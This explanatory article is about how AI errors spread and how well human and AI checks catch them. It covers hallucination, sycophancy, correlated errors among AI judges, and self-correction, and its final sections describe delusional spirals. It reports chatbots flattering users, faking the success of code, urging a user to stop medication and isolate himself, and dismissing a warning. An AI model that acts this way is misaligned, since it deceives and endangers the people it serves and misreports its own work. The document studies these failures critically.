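# Human checking of AI outputs and the spread of unchecked errors

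## How an AI error is passed on, and what counts as a check

Large language models are programs that learn statistical patterns from large collections of text and use them to generate answers, summaries, code and other writing. People use these outputs in reports, scientific papers, software and decisions. Some are wrong, and an error can spread once somebody accepts it. A colleague may rely on the document that contains the error, another model may retrieve that document as a source, or a developer may use it to train a later model. How far the error spreads depends on whether anyone compares it with something that would expose it.

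A case from English policing shows the process on a small scale. In October 2025 West Midlands Police wrote a report about a coming football match between Aston Villa and the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv. It described a November 2023 game against West Ham United as Maccabi's most recent match in the UK, but that game never took place. Cooke (2026), the chief inspector of constabulary, reported in *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* that an interviewee from the force traced the claim to a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant, and called it an AI hallucination.

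The force gave the report to Birmingham's Safety Advisory Group, a panel that advises on the safety of sports events, for a meeting on 24 October. The group had already decided on 16 October to exclude Maccabi's fans, so the invented match did not cause the ban. But the group's chair intended to rely on the report when the group reconsidered the question. Inaccurate statements about disorder at an earlier Maccabi match in Amsterdam also passed from a police letter of 10 October into the report, and one officer told the inspectors that the force drew its main media messages from the report. Some of the claims about Amsterdam also came from an AI search, according to the Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026), which followed a parliamentary inquiry. On 1 December, when the committee's MPs asked about the West Ham match, the chief constable attributed it to "social media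 scraping". On 6 January he attributed it to a Google search. The MPs did not learn the correct origin until they received a letter of 12 January.

Checking a list of past fixtures at any of these steps would have shown that the sentence was false. Cooke found that the force had not properly validated everything it relied on, because some of the report's material had never passed through its intelligence structure.

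### Hallucination and sycophancy

A hallucination is a model's plausible statement that is false or refers to something that does not exist. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

Their explanation starts with the first stage of training, in which a model learns the distribution of a large body of text. Spelling follows patterns that a model can learn. Birthdays do not, and a model cannot infer a date that it has rarely or never met. The researchers made this exact by relating the generation of statements to a simpler task, which is to sort statements into valid ones and errors when half of the test items are of each kind. If V is the set of valid statements, E the set of plausible errors, and δ a measure of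 miscalibration that is usually small after this stage, then

error rate in generation ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − |V|/|E| − δ.

A birthday has one right date and 364 wrong ones, so the ratio of right to wrong answers, |V|/|E|, is tiny, and a model that cannot tell the right date from the wrong ones must often generate a wrong one. A related bound implies that if 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear exactly once, the model can be expected to hallucinate on at least 20% of birthdays at the end of this stage.

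Later training could teach a model to admit ignorance, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage it. Most of them give one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a one-in-ten chance of being right therefore scores a tenth of a point more, on average, than saying "I don't know".

*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites a proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination across all inputs. The proof does not establish how often errors occur, and rates differ considerably between models. On a knowledge test in Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, while two Gemini 4 models share the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not answer correctly. A model with 70 right answers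 out of 100 and a rate of 4% would therefore give about one wrong answer and decline the other 29.

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with or validate the user even when this makes its answers less accurate. One source is reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training stage in which people judge answers and developers adjust the model towards the ones those people rate highly. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that sycophancy survives this stage. It can spread errors that start with the user, who may bring a false belief to a chatbot and receive what looks like confirmation.

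### Three feedback loops

A feedback loop is a process in which an AI output influences people or records that later influence AI outputs. The shortest loop occurs within a single conversation, because for each new answer the model processes the exchange so far, including its own earlier mistakes. *HalluHard* (2026) counted how many incorrect references from a model's first answer reappeared in later answers. Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256 (about 4%), GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166 (about 20%), and the "thinking" version of GPT-5.2 repeated 12.5%.

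Medical dialogues show a similar pattern. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from real patients' questions, GPT-5 went wrong in 38.6% of turns that followed a wrong answer and 6.3% of turns that followed a correct one. Across the five models tested, the error rate after a wrong answer ranged from 35% to 44%. The earlier mistake may not have caused the later one, since a patient with an unusual condition may ask several hard questions in a row. The repeated references are more direct evidence, because the same false item returns. Both tests used models older than today's best.

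In systems of several AI agents, one model's output becomes the next model's input, so a person need not be involved at every turn. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) tracked individual claims along such chains in 500 experiments with three models. Many agents also keep a memory between sessions. Liu and colleagues observe that these memories do not separate validated claims from speculation, so a stored error persists and spreads into later work.

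Errors can also spread more slowly, through shared records such as the scientific literature, websites and office files. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* describes how Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, tested this with an invented eye condition called bixonimania. In early 2024 her team published two blog posts and two preprints, which are papers that have not gone through peer review. They filled the preprints with jokes, such as funding from a "Galactic Triad", and included a plain statement in at least one that the whole paper was made up. By April 2024 Copilot, Gemini and ChatGPT were all presenting the condition as real, sometimes to users who had only described symptoms. Some scientists then cited the preprints in their own papers. Because people planted this error, the case does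 not show how often AI mistakes enter the literature, but it does show that errors in shared records can reach both AI models and researchers who do not read what they cite.

Publishing a correction may not stop chatbots from repeating an error. The British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) asked several chatbots about fake content and false claims then circulating online, and received misinformation both before and after it had written about them.

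The third loop runs through training data, where an error can outlast the document it came from. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) traced the meaningless phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" to two papers from the 1950s, where a scanning program had joined words from neighbouring columns. The phrase turned up again in Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019, probably through mistranslation, since the Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot. To find out which models had absorbed it, the researchers gave each model snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-2 and BERT, both early models, did not produce the phrase, but GPT-3 did so consistently, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The most likely source was CommonCrawl, a huge collection of web pages that developers use for training. By April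 2025 the phrase had appeared in 22 papers.

The original mistake was again not an AI's, and nobody has established how many of the 22 papers got the phrase from a chatbot. The case does document well how an error persists. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* credits the discovery to a pseudonymous Russian chemist who posted a comment about it online in November 2022. The publisher Elsevier at first defended the wording and later issued a correction, but correcting a paper does not change a model already trained on it. Filtering the phrase out of future training data would also remove the articles that explain why it is nonsense.

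Machine-made errors spread the same way in languages with few speakers. Global Voices' *Lost in translation* (2026) describes well-meaning people who publish machine translations in these languages without the expertise to judge them. The pages stay online unchanged, and developers collect them to improve the next models.

### What counts as a check

A check is any comparison of an output with something that could show it to be wrong. The verifier is the person, program or experiment that performs the check. Several things people do with an AI answer feel like checking but don't meet this definition of a check.

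People most often try to check an AI output by rereading it. A reader who has only the text can judge whether it is plausible, but hallucinations are by definition plausible. In April 2026 Sam Illingworth asked Claude to summarise a research paper, and the summary included a finding that poetry boosts memory by 27%. The paper was a study of poetry workshops on environmental change, and it contained no such figure and did not deal with memory. *AI Invented a Finding in My Own Research Paper* (Illingworth, 2026) explains that he noticed the error only because he had written the paper himself, and that a precise number makes a sentence feel checked. His reading counted as a check because he could compare the summary with what he knew of the study, which a stranger could not have done. Any attentive reader can catch some errors, though, because the question contains all the information needed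 to check the answer. For example, DeepSeek-V3 counted two or three Ds in "DEEPSEEK" in all ten trials, and a reader can check that by counting the letters.

A fluent explanation does little to check an answer. Stein, in *When the Machine Is Usually Right*, imagines an office worker who asks an assistant whether a contract clause is enforceable, receives a confident answer with legal precedents, skims it and sends an email based on it. The essay has no data of its own, but it is right that people without a standard for judging an answer fall back on its polish. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't help much either. Liu and colleagues cite experiments in which a model's written reasoning often did not reflect how it had reached its answer. The precedents in Stein's example help to check the answer only if someone looks them up.

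Two AI models may share mistakes (correlated errors), and when they do, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A person who doubted Copilot's account of bixonimania in April 2024 and turned to Gemini would have found agreement, since both drew on the same planted material. Asking one model the same question several times can expose a guess, as it did when a model gave three different dates for Kalai's birthday, at most one of which could be right. But Liu and colleagues note that an error learned in training will recur in every sample, so repeating the question does not expose it.

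### How much checking stops an error

Two quantities describe how well a system of checks works. Coverage is the share of outputs that are checked, and the catch rate is the share of errors in those checked outputs that the check detects. An escaped error is one that people accept and use, either because the output wasn't checked or because the check missed the error. The police report was partly a failure of coverage, because some of its material never reached the staff who would normally have validated it.

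High coverage does not make up for a poor catch rate. *From Questions to Queries to Insights* (2026) describes an AI system that turns plain-language questions about crash data into database queries, with a second AI component as judge. The researchers ran the judge on all 297 outputs. It accepted 33 of the 55 incorrect outputs, a catch rate of 40%, and rejected 17 of the 242 correct ones. The share of errors fell from 18.5% of all outputs to 12.8% of the accepted ones. An improved judge still accepted 31 of the 55 incorrect outputs.

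A simple calculation, meant as an illustration and not taken from any study, shows how the two quantities combine. Suppose that people or models copy each accepted error into k later outputs. Let v be the coverage and d the catch rate. A check then stops each copy with probability vd, and each error leaves on average

r = k(1 − vd)

successors. When r is above 1, the number of copies tends to grow from step to step. When r is below 1, the chain dies out. With k = 2 and d = 0.6, raising the coverage from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers r from 1.4 to 0.92, which is just enough. The table gives r for other values, again with k = 2.

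| Coverage (v) | Catch rate 0.4 | Catch rate 0.6 | Catch rate 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.60 | 1.40 | 1.10 |
| 0.9 | 1.28 | 0.92 | 0.38 |
| 1.0 | 1.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |

The first judge of the crash-data queries had a catch rate of 0.4. A check that weak would not end the chain even if it examined every output.

The formula assumes that successive checks fail independently, so that an error missed once is as likely as any other to be caught the next time. This is often false. A sentence that gets past one reader because it sounds right will probably sound right to the next. Suppose that 60% of new errors are of a kind the check always catches, and the other 40% are of a kind it never catches. The average catch rate for new errors is still 0.6, so with k = 2 and v = 0.9 the first step still gives r = 0.92. After that, the catchable errors nearly disappear while the others double at every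 step. At the fifth step an original error has 12.8 copies on average, whereas the formula gives 0.66. Raising the coverage to 100% would still leave 12.8 copies, because the additional checks would miss the same kind of error.

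## What makes a check independent

Adding checks does little good if they all miss the same errors. A second opinion is worth having only if it could have differed from the first, and the same holds for a chatbot's agreement with its user. If a chatbot agrees with 90% of the users who are right and 90% of those who are wrong, its agreement is no evidence that the user is right. If it agrees with 90% of the users who are right but only 10% of those who are wrong, its agreement multiplies the odds that the user is right by nine.

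In *Wavering Oracles*, Nee, Zhong and Ni (2026) used 600 multiple-choice questions to compare how ten models responded when a user proposed a different answer. If a model answered correctly, the user's next message proposed a wrong option, and if it answered wrongly, the message proposed the right one. SmolLM3-3B, a small open model, adopted the proposed option every time, so its agreement was no evidence that the option was right. GPT-4o accepted 79.9% of the correct proposals and gave up a right answer in only 8.3% of cases when the proposal was wrong, so its agreement was some evidence.

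A check is independent if its mistakes do not depend on the output, the model or the user's belief being checked. Most checks are only partly independent.

### Examples chosen to fit a belief

A chatbot can mislead a user without saying "you're right", by offering only examples that fit what the user already thinks. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, worked out how this affects a rational user, who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires.

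The user starts with some evidence d₀ and gives each hypothesis h a probability p(h|d₀). The user then picks one hypothesis, h\*, with that probability and tells the chatbot about it. An unbiased chatbot ignores h\* and draws its examples from the world as it is. Each example shifts the user's belief toward the hypotheses that predict the real world well. If the true hypothesis is among those the user considers, the user's belief in it approaches certainty.

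A sycophantic chatbot instead draws its next example, d₁, from the examples that would be likely if h\* were true. The user doesn't know this and updates in the usual way. To find the average belief of many such users, Batista and Griffiths averaged over the hypotheses they might state and the examples they would then receive:

average new belief in h = Σ over d₁ of [ p(d₁|h) p(h|d₀) / Σ over h′ of p(d₁|h′) p(h′|d₀) ] × [ Σ over h\* of p(d₁|h\*) p(h\*|d₀) ].

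The first bracket is Bayes' rule, and the second is the probability that the chatbot shows the example d₁. The sum in the second bracket equals the denominator in the first, so the two cancel. This leaves the sum of p(d₁|h) p(h|d₀) over all possible examples, which equals p(h|d₀), the belief the users started with.

Imagine 100 users who want to know whether an urn contains 80% red balls or 80% blue ones. The urn is mostly red, but each user thinks there is a 30% chance of that, so 30 users tell the chatbot "red" and 70 tell it "blue". The sycophantic chatbot then draws a ball for each user from the kind of urn that user named. On average, 38 users see a red ball and raise their belief that the urn is mostly red to 63%, while 62 see a blue ball and lower it to 10%. The average belief is still 30%. If the chatbot had drawn from the real urn, 80 users would have seen a red ball and the average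 would have risen to 52%.

The individual users' beliefs do change, however. Someone who keeps saying "blue" and sees eight blue balls in ten draws ends up more than 99.9% sure of the blue urn. Users who keep saying "red" become just as sure of the red one. Everyone ends up nearly certain, but about 30 people are right and 70 are wrong.

The users' only mistake is to assume that the examples come from the world. They need not be prone to wishful thinking or in the habit of seeking confirmation. Users who knew how the chatbot chose the examples would not change their beliefs, because the chatbot would have shown the same balls whichever urn was real.

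### The rule-discovery experiment

Batista and Griffiths then tested the idea on 557 people recruited online, using a version of a puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to discover the rule behind them, which was that all three numbers must be even. In each of three rounds, they saw a sequence, proposed a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be right. GPT-5.1 supplied the later sequences, with different instructions for each of five groups. For a participant who had guessed "numbers that go up by 2", a confirming sequence might be 8-10-12 and a disconfirming one 2-8-14, both of which follow the true rule.

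| What the chatbot did | Participants who found the rule |
|---|---|
| Showed random even numbers | 29.5% |
| Showed even numbers that broke the participant's rule | 14.1% |
| Praised the participant's thinking, with no instructions about the numbers | 11.8% |
| Showed even numbers that fitted the participant's rule | 8.4% |
| Ran the task in its default manner | 5.9% |

People who used the default chatbot became 5.4 points more confident on average, and those who saw confirming sequences became 9.5 points more confident, although fewer than one in ten in either group had found the rule. Those who saw random sequences became 56.8 points less confident. Most of them didn't find the rule either, but they had learned that their guess was doubtful.

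The gap between random sequences and the default chatbot is large and very unlikely to be chance (p < .001), though the researchers had not planned that comparison. They had planned to compare confirming with disconfirming sequences, but that difference, 5.7 percentage points, was not statistically significant (p = .143). The experiment therefore gives good evidence for examples that ignore the user's guess and much weaker evidence for examples that contradict it. This fits the definition of an independent check, because the user's guess still determines what a chatbot shows if the chatbot always contradicts it.

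Dropout also differed between groups, with 16.1% of participants in the random-sequence group giving no final confidence rating, compared with 1.8% in the confirming group. If the same 16.1% also gave no final guess, and none of them would have found the rule, the discovery rate for random sequences would drop to about 25%, still about four times the rate for the default chatbot. The task is a more serious limitation, because it was an abstract puzzle that took about five minutes and had nothing at stake. People may respond differently when they discuss their health or politics.

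### Asking the same model again

Asking a model the same question again exposes some guesses, but not the errors the model learned in training. Repetition can still improve answers. *Statistically Supported LLM Ingredient and Recipe Data Collection in Computational Nutrition* (2026) cites work in which taking the most common of many answers raised accuracy on reasoning tests by up to 18 percentage points.

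*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested how well such consistency predicts correctness. Fifty-three participants in a graduate computer science course asked models of the GPT-4.1 family difficult science and mathematics questions, 50 times each, collecting 265,000 answers. A model's agreement with itself predicted correctness only weakly, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. On the science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, and 48% of those consistent answers were wrong. The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent and slightly more accurate.

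The best models now get far more of these questions right, so the 48% figure does not apply to them. But in an exploratory test, Ding found similar overconfidence in Claude models, so the problem is not limited to one company's models.

### Asking a model to review its own answer

Self-review is at least a different task from answering. It can find errors, but it can also change correct answers to wrong ones. In the tests described here, the models reviewed their answers without new evidence, such as search results or program output.

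One obstacle is that models often fail to correct mistakes in their own text. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) planted identical mistakes either in the user's message or in the model's own answer and counted how often the model reached the right result. Across 14 open models without special training in step-by-step reasoning, the success rate was on average 64.5% lower when the mistake was in the model's own answer. At that rate, a model that recovered from 80 of 100 mistakes in the user's message would recover from only 28 in its own. Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake closed 89.3% of the gap, so the models were often able to correct mistakes they had otherwise left in place.

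When Tsui pasted answers containing mistakes that models had really made into new conversations and presented them as somebody else's, the models caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of the mistakes. Planted mistakes are easier to catch because many are slips that the model would not have made itself. When a model gets something wrong on its own, it may lack the knowledge to see the problem, however the answer is presented.

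The other obstacle is that revision can make right answers wrong. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, Zhang (2026) had 29 open models revise their answers to three sets of questions. Accuracy fell for 20 of 28 models in reading comprehension, 10 of 28 in school arithmetic and 9 of 26 in causal reasoning. Some gains were large. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy in arithmetic rose from about 17% to 43%, as it corrected 381 wrong answers and spoiled 44 right ones. The larger Llama-3.1-70B corrected 122 answers in reading comprehension but spoiled 159.

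Zhang sums up the trade-off in a formula:

change in accuracy = (share wrong at first × share of those repaired) − (share right at first × share of those spoiled).

Suppose that, when a model revises its answers, it corrects 40% of the wrong ones and spoils 3% of the right ones. If half of its first answers are right, revision raises accuracy by 18.5 percentage points. If 95% are right, revision lowers accuracy by 0.85 points, because there are few errors to correct and many right answers to spoil. Revision therefore helps a good model only if it spoils very few right answers.

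How well a model can check its own answers depends on the task. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) tested five models on logic puzzles that require assigning true or false to each variable so that a whole formula is true. Finding such an assignment is hard, but checking one only takes substituting the values. Self-review removed about 66% of the errors on average, and no model changed more than 2.1% of its answers from right to wrong. Claude Haiku 4.5 went from 75.6% to 93.6% correct without changing any right answers to wrong ones. On expert-level questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, Gemini 2.5 Pro changed 10.6% of all answers from wrong to right and 9.3% from right to wrong, a net gain of about 1.3 points. On those questions, the model could check its answers only against the same knowledge it had used to produce them.

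### Asking a different model

A second model brings different training and perhaps different knowledge. How much it adds depends on whether it misses the same errors as the first. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the exact relation. If two verifiers miss shares p₁ and p₂ of the errors, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then

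share missed by both = p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁)) √(p₂(1 − p₂)).

If each verifier misses 20% of the errors, the formula becomes 0.04 + 0.16ρ. Out of 100 errors, the first verifier misses 20. If the misses are independent, ρ is 0, and the second verifier catches 16 of those 20, so 4 get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, it catches 8 and 12 get through. If the two always miss the same items, ρ is 1, and the second verifier catches none, so all 20 get through, as many as with one verifier.

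Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 15 models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and found an average correlation between their errors of 0.46 on a mix of easier tests and 0.38 on a harder one. If two verifiers' misses were that strongly correlated, between 10% and 11% of the errors in the example would escape both. The second verifier would catch about half of the errors the first missed, whereas an independent one would catch four-fifths.

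Models also tend to give the same wrong answers when they get the same questions wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) studied more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Accurate models had more similar errors than weak ones did, even when they came from different companies. A judge model that makes the same mistake as the model it grades will mark that mistake as correct. Kim and colleagues found that judges overstated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves for this reason.

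Choosing a verifier from another company helps less than one might expect. In Chen's tests, the correlation was 0.53 within a company's family of models and 0.46 across families on the easier mix, and 0.40 and 0.38 on the harder test. Gorbett and colleagues had 15 open models judge true and false claims, and read the judgements from the models' internal activations. With one method of reading them, the correlation was 0.36 for pairs within a family and 0.26 for pairs from different families, but the share of false claims that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another method, the share was slightly higher for pairs from different families. Accuracy can matter more than correlation. By the formula, if two verifiers each miss 20% of errors, lowering their correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces joint misses from 9.8% to 8.2%, while halving each verifier's misses and leaving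 the correlation at 0.36 reduces them to 4.2%.

### Panels of models

Adding more models soon stops helping. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families to judge how pairs of sentences relate, for instance whether one follows from the other. One hundred people had already labelled each pair, and Kohli took their majority view as the right answer. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula from survey statistics converts this into a number of independent votes:

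effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges. Nine judges with a correlation of 0.39 are worth 2.2 votes, and even an unlimited number would be worth no more than about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9.1% of the time, against roughly 0.02% if they had judged independently. Kohli estimates that panels of people would supply between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes on such tasks, assuming that the annotators are interchangeable. Some of the sentence pairs are ambiguous, so a part of what counts as error here is a departure from majority opinion.

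In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) repeated the exercise with 32 judges on similar material and still counted only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. They could improve smaller panels by replacing one or two of the strongest models with weaker ones that made different mistakes.

The same pattern appears on questions with a definite right answer. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model, even though at least one of the 15 had the right answer to 98.4% of the questions. In Chen's larger comparison, all 67 models failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), so a vote among them could not have produced the answers marked correct. Some of those 17 failures may be due to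 a faulty answer key rather than the models' errors.

### What AI verifiers are good for

People can't check everything that AI models now produce. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) argues that human capacity to verify is becoming the main limit on AI's useful output. It also warns that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence, because their blind spots are correlated. The paper offers an economic model and doesn't measure the size of this effect, but the correlations above support the warning.

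The same figures also show that an imperfect AI verifier can be worth having, because its low cost lets it check many more outputs. A person who catches 90% of errors but has time to check only one output in ten stops 9% of all errors, while a model that catches 60% and checks every output stops 60%. This advantage holds as long as people don't treat the model's approval as proof and stop doing careful checks themselves.

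AI verifiers are strongest when a task is easier to check than to do, as with the logic puzzles, because the model can test the answer against explicit conditions instead of relying on its own opinion. The extreme case is a proof checker, a conventional program that accepts a mathematical proof only if every step follows from fixed rules, regardless of who or what wrote it.

Known answers also help, because they supply information that agreement among models cannot. Nee and colleagues found that a plain vote among seven models was right on 88.6% of questions, while the best single model was right on 95.3%. Weighting each model's vote by its record on other questions with known answers raised the vote's accuracy to 96.2%.

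When there is no answer key, disagreement between models is a better guide than agreement because it shows which items a person should check. In Kohli's main test, the nine judges disagreed on 681 of 1,000 items, and their majority was right on 63.1% of these. A person who reviewed only the disputed items would see about 250 of the panel's 280 errors. They would miss the other 29 because all nine judges had made the same mistake.

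## How an agreeing chatbot strengthens a false belief

In a long conversation, a chatbot's agreement can affect what the user says next, and the chatbot may then agree with that too. If this makes the user more and more confident of something false, the result is a delusional spiral. Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modeled this process mathematically in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. The user in their model is perfectly rational, like the one in Batista and Griffiths' analysis.

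### One round of the conversation

The user wants to know which of two statements is true. In one of the paper's examples, the statements are "vaccines are safe", which is true, and "vaccines are dangerous". Each round has four steps.

1. The user states an opinion. Someone who sees a 70% chance that vaccines are dangerous says so with a probability of 70%, and otherwise says that they are safe.
2. The chatbot privately draws two facts, much like two headlines from the day's news. Each fact points to the true statement with a probability of 3/5 and to the false one with a probability of 2/5.
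3. The chatbot reports one fact. With probability π it answers sycophantically and gives whatever report most strengthens the opinion the user has just stated, even if it has to invent the fact. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
4. The user updates the belief, and the next round begins.

A naive user assumes that the chatbot always picks at random. A fact that points to danger is 1.5 times as likely if vaccines are dangerous as if they are safe (3/5 divided by 2/5), so each such report multiplies the user's odds on danger by 1.5. A user who starts out 50% sure that vaccines are dangerous becomes 60% sure after one report, 88% after five and just over 99% after twelve, if they all point to danger. Chandra and colleagues counted a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user became at least 99% sure of the false statement within 100 rounds. They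 simulated 10,000 conversations for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1.

With an impartial chatbot (π = 0), spirals were very rare because they require an unlucky run of misleading facts. A standard formula for random walks gives at most a 0.8% chance of one. The rate rose with π, was significantly above this baseline at π = 0.1, and reached 50% at π = 1. At π = 1, the chatbot's reports contain no information about vaccines, and the user becomes sure of whichever opinion gains an early lead. A user who is 80% sure of the false statement states it in 80% of rounds and receives support each time, which makes them more likely to state it again.

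Chandra and colleagues also simulated a chatbot that, with probability π, reports a random fact, true or false, regardless of what the user has said. It misled some users, but significantly fewer than the sycophantic chatbot did at every value of π above zero. At π = 1, the model's settings imply that about 23% of users would be misled, less than half the rate for the sycophantic chatbot. Random errors partly cancel because they point in both directions, while sycophantic errors add up because they follow the user's opinion.

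### Why true facts can mislead

One possible remedy is to stop the chatbot from inventing facts. In a second set of simulations, it could report only facts it had drawn, but it could still choose which of the two to report. Suppose the user says that vaccines are dangerous. Each fact has a 60% chance of pointing to safety, so both do in 0.6 × 0.6 = 36% of rounds. In the other 64%, at least one fact points to danger, and a sycophantic chatbot reports it. An impartial chatbot would report such a fact in only 40% of rounds.

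If the user says that vaccines are safe, a fully sycophantic chatbot reports a fact pointing to danger only when it has drawn no other kind, which happens in 16% of rounds. The effect of the reports therefore depends on what the user already believes. With these settings, the reports move the user towards the truth on average if their level of belief in the false statement is below about 71%, and further from the truth if it is above that.

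Spirals were less common in these simulations than with a chatbot that could invent facts, but the rate still rose with π and was significantly above the baseline at π = 0.1. Someone using a chatbot that searches the web and cites its sources could therefore check every citation, find them all accurate and still be misled by what the chatbot left out.

### Why a warned user stays vulnerable

The other remedy is to warn the user. In the model, a warned user knows exactly how a sycophantic chatbot picks its reports, but not how often the chatbot is sycophantic (π). She starts by treating every value of π as equally likely, then learns about the chatbot and the vaccines at the same time.

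Warning users helps a great deal. The plots for warned users stop at 1.5%, while the rate for naive users goes up to 50%. If the chatbot flatters constantly, warned users soon notice, discount its reports and remain unsure about the vaccines. But the rate for warned users was still significantly above the baseline for π from 0.1 to 0.5. When a chatbot flatters only some of the time, a user who is wrong and happens to receive several supporting facts can't reliably tell whether the chatbot is agreeing out of flattery or because the user is right.

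Combining the remedies kept the rates within the same 1.5%, but they were still significantly above the baseline from π = 0.2 upwards. Warned users did slightly worse with the chatbot that reported only true facts than with the one that made facts up. Chandra and colleagues suspect that selective reporting is harder to detect than invention.

No warning would remove all the risk, because a person who is 99% sure can still be wrong. A user who starts at even odds and understands the chatbot's strategy has, by probability theory, at most a 1 in 99 chance of ever becoming 99% sure of the false statement, averaged over the values of π she considered possible. A rate near 1% therefore doesn't mean the warning failed. Real warnings are much weaker than the one in the model, though, because nobody can tell users exactly how a chatbot selects what it reports.

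### What a late check must achieve

Once a user firmly holds a false belief, the strength of a check matters more than the number of checks. The usual measure of strength is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if one statement is true than if the other is. Each fact in the model has a ratio of 1.5. A user who is 99% sure of the false statement has odds of 99 to 1, and needs to see 12 more contrary facts than supporting ones to fall below even odds (99 / 1.5¹² ≈ 0.76, or a belief of 43%).

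Even an impartial chatbot would need about 60 rounds to deliver them, because on average two of every five facts it reports support the false belief. A fully sycophantic one would confirm the belief in 99 rounds out of 100. A single test with a likelihood ratio of 1,000 would lower confidence in the belief from 99% to 9%.

Such tests exist for many claims. Someone who thinks he can break encryption can ask an acquaintance to encrypt a short message and then try to read it. If a working method would fail no more than once in 1,000 attempts, one failure has a likelihood ratio of about 1,000 against his claim. But the test becomes much weaker if he accepts an excuse for the failure. If he decides that a working method would fail half the time, perhaps because of a software bug, the ratio drops to 2 and his belief falls only from 99% to 98%.

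### Eugene Torres

Eugene Torres, a 42-year-old accountant in Manhattan, began using ChatGPT in 2024 for spreadsheets and legal advice. In May 2025 he started to discuss simulation theory with it, the idea that people live in a digital copy of the world, according to New York Times reporting in The Star's *They asked an AI chatbot questions. The answers sent them spiraling* (2025). During the following week, according to the same reporting quoted in Longreads (2025), Torres came to believe he was trapped in a false universe. ChatGPT told him to stop taking sleeping pills and an anti-anxiety drug, take more ketamine and have "minimal interaction" with other people, and he complied. He and his mother said he had no history of mental illness that might have caused a break with reality.

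His friends and family could have challenged his belief, but he cut ties with them on the chatbot's advice. By his account, less than a week into the episode, a message urging him to seek mental help appeared in the chat and quickly vanished. Tom's Hardware reports that ChatGPT dismissed it as outside interference.

Torres eventually challenged the story, but he put his doubts to the same chatbot. eWeek's *Inside the AI Conversations Pushing People to the Brink* reports that ChatGPT "confessed" to having lied to him and manipulated him, and claimed to have done the same to 12 other people. In this apparent correction, the chatbot was agreeing with his newest suspicion, just as it had agreed with the earlier ones. He then came to believe that he had to protect the chatbot's morality. Questioning the chatbot changed what he believed without giving him any evidence from outside the conversation.

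### Allan Brooks

Allan Brooks, a 47-year-old recruiter who lived near Toronto, tried several outside checks, and one of them worked. DT Next's *Chatbots can go into a delusional spiral. Here’s how it happens* carries the New York Times report on his case. Reporters analysed a transcript of more than 3,000 pages, covering 300 hours of conversation over 21 days in May 2025.

The conversation began with a question about pi. Brooks said that current ways of modelling the world seemed like a two-dimensional approach to a four-dimensional universe, and ChatGPT called this "incredibly insightful". Over the following days, Brooks developed a supposed new kind of mathematics with ChatGPT, which said it could break the encryption that protects global payments.

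Brooks had doubts from the first evening. He asked for a reality check more than 50 times, and each time ChatGPT assured him that the discovery was real. When he asked for proof, ChatGPT first wrote real programs to attack the encryption, then faked success when they made little progress. Brooks had not finished high school and couldn't judge the code. His best friend saw screenshots of the conversation and came to believe in the discovery too.

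Brooks wrote to security professionals and government agencies at the chatbot's urging. Only one person replied, a mathematician at a US federal agency who asked for proof. That request could have led to a decisive test. The others' silence was evidence against his findings, but ChatGPT told him that people weren't answering because the findings were so serious, and that a national security agency was probably watching him. According to Michigan Public (2026), the lack of replies still began to weaken his certainty.

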